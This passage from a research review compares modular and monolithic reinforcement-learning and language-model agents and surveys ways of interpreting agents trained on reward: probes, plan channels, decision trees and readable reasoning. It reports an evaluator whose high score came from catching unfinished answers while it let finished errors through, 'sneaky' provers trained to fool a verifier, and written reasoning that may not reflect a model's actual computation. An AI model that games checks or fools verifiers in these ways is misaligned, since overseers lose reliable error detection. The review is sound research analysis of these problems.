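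The modular agent's average return over six random seeds was −2,799, compared with −3,778 for the recurrent network and −4,728 for the feedforward one. Its results also varied the most between seeds, with a standard deviation of 964. Its lead over the recurrent network is about twice the standard error, which is promising but not conclusive with so few runs. The feedforward network is a weak comparison because its training was unstable.

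None of the agents learned to do the task well. Reaching food gave a reward of 10, while each step close to the predator incurred a penalty of at least 26. A return of −2,799 is therefore roughly what an agent would get from spending 100 of an episode's maximum 256 steps near the predator. An earlier experiment with three seeds gave very different returns, of −515, −987 and −2,880, though the agents ranked in the same order.

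By the end of training, the arbiter gave almost all the control to one controller at a time. It may have switched decisively between controllers, or one controller may have taken over, as sometimes happens with learned options. Staples accepts that selecting a single controller does not guarantee selecting the right one.

A designer can also divide an agent by the kind of calculation each part does. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, trained agents on a task designed for monkeys. The agent had to steer to a target that disappeared after 0.3 seconds, using only noisy information about its own speed. In the modular agent, a network with memory estimated the agent's situation, and separate networks without memory used this estimate to choose actions and predict their value. The other agents combined some or all of these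 jobs in one network.

Across eight random seeds, agents with a modular value network learned faster and more consistently. Fully modular agents also coped better with two changes they had not trained for, a different joystick sensitivity and random pushes. All the agents learned from a single reward and mastered the original task, so modularity mainly affected how quickly they learned and how well they adapted. The designers knew that the task depended on tracking position, and they caution that no single structure helps with every task.

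### Teams of language models

*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more practical test with AgentFlow, a language-model system that divides the work among four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A planner chooses the next subgoal and a tool, an executor uses the tool, a verifier checks whether the system has enough information to stop, and a generator writes the answer. A shared memory records each step in a form people can read.

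Li and colleagues trained only the planner. They gave every decision it made on a given question the same outcome reward. The table shows average percentage accuracy on each type of task. The monolithic models also used tools.

| Tasks | Best monolithic model | AgentFlow before training | AgentFlow after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for facts | 39.0 | 47.2 | 57.3 |
| General assistance | 19.1 | 17.2 | 33.1 |
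| Mathematics | 37.0 | 31.7 | 51.5 |
| Science | 59.4 | 56.5 | 63.5 |

Except on search tasks, AgentFlow performed worse than the best monolithic model until Li and colleagues trained its planner. Across six benchmarks, training the Qwen planner on reward raised average accuracy by 17.2 percentage points, while training it to imitate GPT-4o lowered accuracy by 19.0 points. Replacing the untrained Qwen planner with the stronger GPT-4o, also untrained for the task, raised accuracy by 5.8 points.

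AgentFlow shows that an engineer can improve a whole system by retraining one module. It is weaker evidence that modular systems outperform monolithic ones, because the monolithic models specialised in either search or code, several started from a different version of Qwen, and AgentFlow could use a wider range of tools. Four modules working over several turns may also use much more computation than one model.

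Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, made a closer comparison by training single agents and teams from the same Qwen3 models. They tested three kinds of team:

- A generator answers, and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back with criticism.
- Three voters answer separately, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- An orchestrator writes a plan, three workers attempt the problem, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

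Every role received the same reward for the team's final answer. In one version, each role had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen model. The table shows how many percentage points these teams were ahead of one answer from a trained single agent.

| Task and model size | Generator and evaluator | Voters | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.6 billion parameters | +8.2 | −2.8 | +4.7 |
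| Mathematics, 1.7 billion | +7.6 | +1.0 | +5.5 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | +8.6 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Code, 0.6 billion | +3.5 | +1.3 | +4.1 |
| Code, 1.7 billion | +3.3 | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| Code, 4 billion | −3.0 | −1.1 | +0.3 |

These figures make the teams look better than they are, because each team writes several responses to each problem. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested each team with the model they had trained as a single agent in every role. This model did as well as or better than the voters and the orchestrator and workers that had been trained as teams. Only the generator and evaluator did better when trained as a team, on mathematics at every model size and on code at the two smaller sizes.

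Even that advantage came largely from a 5,120-token limit on each mathematics response. The evaluator learned to send back unfinished answers, and the generator learned to complete them. At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished answer did about as well as the trained evaluator, and letting a single agent write a longer response closed most of the gap.

The evaluator's name is therefore misleading, because the evaluator had learned to detect incomplete answers. In one test with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it sent back 683 of the 756 wrong answers that were unfinished, but only 2 of the 99 that were finished.

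In mathematics, the voters, workers and generators from trained teams also gave less accurate answers on their own than the same model trained as a single agent. The generator did worse partly because it had adapted to a system in which it could rely on another turn to finish.

When all the roles shared one adapter, they usually learned more slowly. The training method gave evaluators and other roles with short outputs a large share of each update, so the roles that solved the problems had less influence. Correcting this imbalance made the shared version learn as fast as the separate one and reach a similar peak, so some of the apparent benefit of separate modules came from a training setting. Zeng and colleagues trained each combination only once, so small differences in their results may be due to chance.

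Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled computation more strictly but did not train the teams. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same total number of reasoning tokens. The questions required several facts, and the models included versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let C be everything a single agent knows about a problem, and let M be the message that one member of a team passes to the next. If Pₑ is the lowest achievable probability of a wrong answer, then

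Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

An agent that has C could write the message itself and then do whatever its receiver would have done. This argument has the same weakness as the one about a fixed hierarchy, which uses the same reasoning, because real agents do not make perfect use of what they have. Tran and Kiela predict that teams will become competitive when a single agent struggles with a long or noisy context.

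With 100 reasoning tokens, too few for a useful chain of thought, the single agent averaged 29% and a pair of debating agents 37%. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39% and the debaters 38%. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent's result was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. This suggests that many reported advantages of teams come from extra computation. Training the teams might change the result, since their members might learn from reward to write more useful messages.

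### Would competition remove the structure?

Some AI safety researchers worry that competition will discourage developers from building modular systems. They argue that people can oversee a system more easily if it consists of limited parts they can test separately. But if a system without such parts performs better, developers who insist on them will lose customers. Developers might then abandon a safer design even if they would all prefer to keep it. Researchers often call the performance lost to safety an alignment tax.

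In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler gives reasons to expect imposed structure to reduce performance only slightly. People usually want AI to perform particular tasks, such as translating a document or designing a chip, and these tasks have limited budgets and clear end points. Developers can build a service for each task and use existing services to develop new ones faster. On this view, AI could become extremely capable without anyone building a single agent that pursues broad goals of its own.

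Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts for itself is more useful than one that waits for a person to approve each suggestion. Branwen adds that such a system can become more intelligent by learning which data to collect, which tools to use and how long to think. Developers would therefore have strong reasons to turn limited tools into agents and train them on results.

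In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods based on search and learning overtook these systems as computers became more powerful. If the same happens with agents, hand-designed modules will help only until developers can train agents enough to do without them.

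The experiments support Drexler's view that dividing a system into parts need not make it perform worse. AgentFlow's trained modular system beat the monolithic models it was compared with, and simple rules beat every learning agent in the recycling plant. However, AgentFlow's modules are less limited than Drexler's services. All four are copies of a general-purpose language model with different instructions, and the planner chooses its own subgoals and learns from the final result. Assigning these roles gives engineers places to inspect and intervene, but does not by itself limit what each part can do.

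AgentFlow's results also support Gwern's argument, because training the planner on outcomes improved the system far more than using a stronger model without training. But the system kept its four modules as its planner became a better agent. Gwern's argument is mainly about whether a system acts and learns from the consequences, which a modular system can do. The argument therefore gives clearer reason to expect pressure towards agents than pressure towards monolithic agents.

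The evidence for Sutton's prediction is mixed. On code, the generator and evaluator led by 3.5 points with the smallest model but trailed by 3.0 with the largest. On mathematics, their lead hardly changed. A range of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is too narrow to show what happens at the scale of the most capable models, and the control experiments were much smaller still. In his essay, Sutton argues against hand-designed structure but leaves room for structure that an agent learns. His own OaK architecture depends on learned options.

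Developers sometimes keep modules separate for performance. According to Zeng and colleagues, the makers of Kimi K2.5 froze its sub-agents during team training because it was unclear which agent deserved credit for a result, and because training them all together was unstable. Maus and colleagues report that hand-written rules remain dominant in industry because they are interpretable, reliable and easy to deploy. Competition therefore does not always favour the most flexible system a developer could train.

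But competition selects structure for usefulness, which may not make it safe. The trained evaluator improved its team's score while letting almost every finished mistake through. A developer judging by the score would keep it, even though it would badly mislead anyone relying on it to catch errors.

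## Can people understand agents trained on reward?

People may still be able to understand an agent that has no separate parts. Researchers have tried three ways of doing this after training: reading the activations inside the network, replacing the network with a simpler program that imitates it, and, for language models, reading what the model writes before it answers. These methods work even on agents that nobody designed to be understood, whereas designers have to plan ahead for explanations that split the reward into parts.

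Understanding an agent can mean reading its plan, reading its mechanism or guaranteeing its behaviour. Someone who reads the corridor agent's plan learns that it is about to fetch the key and then open the door. Someone who reads its mechanism knows how it arrives at such plans, and could predict what it would do if the key were somewhere else. A guarantee is a proof that something holds from every starting position, for example that the agent will reach the goal. An agent with a readable plan can still fail, and a computer can check a proof about a controller whose rules nobody has read.

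### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search then uses both to choose a move. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether the network's activations contain ideas that human players would recognise.

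They wrote each concept as a function that gives every position a number, such as how much safer one king is than the other. Many of these functions came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. For each concept, they trained a probe to calculate the number from the 16,384 activations in one layer:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are activations, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, so the probe can use only a few activations. Without this limit, a probe might compute the concept itself instead of detecting it in the network. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board and on random targets as checks.

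The measure of a probe's accuracy was r², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks ahead a little before the tree search begins. Probes did badly on some other concepts, many of them about pawns.

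Some of the probes' errors were also informative. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish can handle such captures through search, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to account for them directly.

McGrath and colleagues also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's value estimate. When they used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. With broader concepts, material mattered early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. These results show what AlphaZero's value estimate depends on, but not how AlphaZero predicts the game will continue.

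A probe alone can't show that the network uses a concept, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure only correlation. A probe may even detect something that only accompanies the concept. In the corridor, the agent can stand on square 4 only if the door is open, so a probe for "door open" might partly detect the agent's position.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

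Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people had not already named. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, on the assumption that some concept explained the preference. They represented the concept as a direction v in the network's activations that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ contains the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. Of all the directions that satisfy this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

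To test whether a learner could use each concept, they then trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether this version chose the finished program's moves in new positions. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Schut and colleagues tested whether such directions affect the network's choices by finding directions for known strategic themes and strengthening them in the activations. The network then solved more puzzles on those themes, and the most accurate directions helped most. This is better evidence than a probe alone, but the test used known themes, not the new concepts.

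Finally, four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried different puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

One concept involved provoking a weakness before carrying out a plan. In one position, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to make the opponent advance a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square where most players would have put it immediately. The advanced pawn later makes a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

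These numbers are small. Each grandmaster attempted 12 or 16 puzzles in each test. Together they improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, and the fourth solved only one more than before. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, so general practice may explain some of the improvement. Schut and colleagues did make that comparison with the earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned much more from positions chosen for the concept than from random ones.

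The researchers used AlphaZero's activations to choose the puzzles, and the grandmasters learned from the moves without looking inside the network. The experiment shows that experts can pick up some of what a reward-trained agent has learned, but it doesn't give them a way to read AlphaZero's next plan or predict its mistakes.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player must push every box onto a target and can't pull one back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game from reward, without a built-in model of the rules or a planning algorithm. Its network has three layers that keep a memory between moves, and each layer updates its memory three times before each move.

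Researchers trained probes to predict two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square. These probes did far better than probes that used the visible board, so the network had already computed much of what the agent would do.

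The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path turns out to be blocked, the arrows shift to another route. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the arrows became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent was using the time to plan.

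To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They marked the squares on it as "never" and pointed the agent towards the long route by adding the probe's weights to the activations:

g ← g + w

Here g is the list of activations for one square, and w is the probe's weights for "never" or for a direction. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, across 200 levels of each kind. As a control, the researchers added weights from untrained, random probes.

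| Change to the activations | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The controls matter because almost any disturbance sometimes makes the agent take the longer route. The trained probes were much more successful than the controls, so the plans they detect guide the agent. The percentages come from specially designed levels and don't measure how much of the agent's ordinary play the plans explain.

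### From the plan to the mechanism

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that a person can read much of a similar agent's plan without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means that the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction.

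They tested this by repeatedly erasing what selected channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't alone explain the difference. The non-path channels evidently do something useful too, but the researchers could find no clear meaning for 21 of them.

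Directly changing the path channels for boxes and for the agent made the agent take a different move 88.1% of the time. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement worked only 53.2% of the time, partly because they have no effect while the agent is pushing a box. That was still much better than the 20.7% achieved with a probe for the same movements.

Because the plan is visible in single channels, the researchers could trace the weights that build it. Some weights place the first few steps of a path next to each box and target. Others extend a path one square at a time, preferably in a straight line. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. The weights also encode where each push leads, so parts of a transition model are visible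 in them, whereas Letcher and colleagues had to calculate one from an agent's values.

This account of the mechanism led to a successful prediction. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger boards its long paths faded before they were complete. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. Someone who could only read the plan would have seen it fade but not known how to fix it.

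The mechanism also doesn't exactly match the reward. The agent lost 0.1 for every step in training, but its path channels don't record the length of a plan. The agent usually prefers the shorter of two routes because that path is the first to connect a box to a target, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer one. An engineer who assumed that the agent compares total rewards would predict the wrong route in such cases.

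This is the strongest evidence that people can recover a readable plan from a network trained on reward. It meets much of the standard that Ringstrom and Schrater set, because a person can see where the agent expects to push each box. But Sokoban is deterministic, so the plan needs no probabilities. The honey badger's planner showed a 70% risk of failure before the badger moved, and nobody has shown that path channels can display such a risk.

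The network's design also helped. It has a set of activations for each square, so the researchers knew where to look for information about that square. Because it uses the same weights everywhere, a path-building rule learned in one corner automatically worked in the others. The researchers found the same main features in four other training runs. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

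### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Another approach is to train a simple program to imitate the network and then use the program instead. A common choice is a decision tree, which selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle.

Recording the network's choices and fitting a tree to them often works badly. The tree makes small mistakes, which take it to states the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow. The best-known solution for trees is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works as follows:

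1. The network plays, and the algorithm records each state and the network's action.
2. The algorithm fits a tree to the record.
3. The tree plays, and the algorithm adds the states it reaches, along with the action the network would have taken in each.
4. The algorithm repeats the second and third steps many times and keeps the best tree.

VIPER improves on an earlier method called DAgger, which follows the same steps, by concentrating on the states where a mistake would cost most. It selects each state for training in proportion to

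V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is the difference between the network's value and the value of the worst action. In the corridor, an agent on square 3 with the door open has a value of 0.90, and its worst action is to go left, worth 0.73. The state gets a weight of 0.17. If going left meant falling into a ravine and earning nothing, the weight would be 0.90, and the tree would train on that state about five times as often.

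In the game of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that won every point, as the original network did. A DAgger tree needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes lost one point on average, so most of the larger tree's nodes added only about one point to its score. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189.

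### Proving that a controller is safe

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because a computer can prove facts about them. They demonstrated this on a simplified Pong with no opponent, where the player must keep a ball from hitting the floor. They set out to prove that whenever the ball starts in the top half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps, which would mean the player never loses.

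The tree and the game's physics both consist of linear rules, each applying in its own region, so the claim can be written as a large set of linear inequalities. A standard solver searches for a starting position that makes the claim false. If the solver shows that none exists, this proves the claim.

The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, which led to a safer action in that situation, and the solver then proved that the player never loses. This repair is also an example of modularity, since it left the rest of the tree unchanged.

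The original network did not fail in that situation, which shows that a tree can behave differently from the network it imitates. A proof about the tree therefore gives no guarantee to an engineer who keeps running the network and treats the tree as an explanation of it. The proof also needs an exact description of the game. Bastani and colleagues had none for the original Pong, so they couldn't attempt the same proof there.

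For that game they instead calculated how far the position would have to change before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds for each of five positions. A tool for checking neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

### Do people understand the trees?

People can prove things about a controller without understanding it. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 end points, so reading the whole policy would mean going through 385 rules, although a person could work out a single action by answering about nine questions if the tree were balanced. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to VIPER on the grounds that people can't work through a deep tree by hand, even though someone can always list the rules that led to an action.

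Simulatability, a person's ability to reproduce what a policy does, can involve working out one action or reading the whole policy. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measured both forms without human subjects by rewriting every policy as a plain program that does one calculation at a time. They used the time the program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action, and the program's size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

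They produced about 40,000 simplified policies, including trees, weighted sums and small neural networks. On simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, these almost always matched the original networks. On simulated robots and Atari games, they did worse on average, even though the Atari policies received the positions of objects instead of raw images. Trees tended to do best on the Atari games and small neural networks on the simple tasks. More interpretable policies sometimes earned more reward, but no single type offered the best balance of interpretability and reward on every task.

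These measures leave out part of what a person needs to know. One of the programs drives a car that must rock back and forth to get up a hill. It calculates three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, then chooses the action with the largest sum. A person could reproduce its choices with a calculator, but the program doesn't explain that the car sometimes has to go backwards to build up speed. Unlike an option kernel, a program that only maps states to actions contains no prediction of what those actions will cause, so a short program can be easier to follow but less informative.

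*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) builds on this work by cutting branches from finished trees. It reports that pruning can simplify a policy without an immediate loss of reward, but that reward falls once the tree becomes too small. It also notes that the number of end points may not reflect how easily people can follow a tree, and calls for controlled user studies.

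A direct test of understanding is to show people the tree and a situation and ask them what the agent will do. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) included this task in a study with human subjects. They also showed participants clips of the original agents and their simplified versions, and asked participants how much they trusted each one. Trust ratings don't measure understanding, because a person may trust an agent that plays well without being able to predict what it will do.

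ReShap also shows that the inputs to a tree matter as much as its size. It compresses each game image into 16 numbers and fits the tree to those. People can understand a question about whether the ball is left of the paddle, but not one about whether feature 11 exceeds 0.4. Accuracy in copying an agent can also mislead. One of Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the data they collected, so any simple program could copy it perfectly on that data.

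### Reading what a language model writes

A language model that reasons in words seems easier to understand. However, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that R1-Zero, a model taught to reason using reinforcement learning alone, reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. The reward depended on results, so training did not encourage the model to make its working clear to a person.

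For its next model, R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of conversational, readable reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included R1-Zero's own reasoning after people had corrected it. DeepSeek then resumed reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language, accepting somewhat lower performance in exchange for readability. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that encouraging consistent language lowered the model's performance, though the finished model still scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

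Mixed languages are a fairly shallow problem, since a program could translate the text, but translation can't restore missing steps or make a wrong argument easier to catch. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. They found that training a model only to give correct answers made its solutions less legible.

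The proposed remedy is to train models in three roles. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. A "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, which gives the verifier harder mistakes to learn from. The training then repeats. A solution full of unexplained leaps is risky for the helpful prover, because the verifier can't easily tell it from a sneaky one.

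During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the verifier used in training was a small model, not a person. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the training may not make readers any safer if they don't know which prover wrote a solution.

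More recent work also finds that training for correctness reduces legibility, but only slightly. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) used another language model to score how easy the reasoning was to follow on four sets of problems. Training for correctness alone lowered the average score by 2.1 points compared with the original model. Training for faithfulness, meaning that the model uses the reasoning it writes, raised the score by 1.5 points.

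Such results are hard to compare because researchers mean different things by legibility, as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Kirchner and colleagues measure whether a weaker checker can catch bad answers. Other researchers ask people or a strong language model whether the text is easy to follow. A strong model may fill in a missing step without noticing, and so give a high score to reasoning that a weaker reader couldn't check.

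### Readable text and actual reasoning

Even perfectly clear text may not show how the model reached its answer, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) warns against assuming that it does. Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" and "aha", which look like moments of reflection. They may mark real reflection, but their presence is not evidence that the answer depends on them.

To test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, one can remove a step and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) calls a step necessary if the answer depends on it and sufficient if that step alone is enough to reach the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, and at most 2% were sufficient. On the sixth, a set of medical questions, only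 24% were necessary. In general-purpose models, less than 18% of steps were necessary, so their answers did not depend on most of the steps they wrote.

This is some evidence that reward can make written reasoning more informative. If a model needs intermediate results to get the right answer, rewarding correct answers can train it to write those results down and use them. But the models differed in many ways besides reward training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reward. A better test would measure one model before and after reward training. Rewarding the text itself, however, can make it less informative, because a model may learn to write whatever scores well.

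Whether a model needs its written steps is also separate from whether people can read them. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese could have contained steps the model needed, while a fluent explanation may contain none. When the steps are both clear and necessary, a reader can follow the plan and may be able to catch an error before the model acts on it. But the reader still doesn't know how the network produces each step from the last, and checking one answer doesn't guarantee anything about the next.
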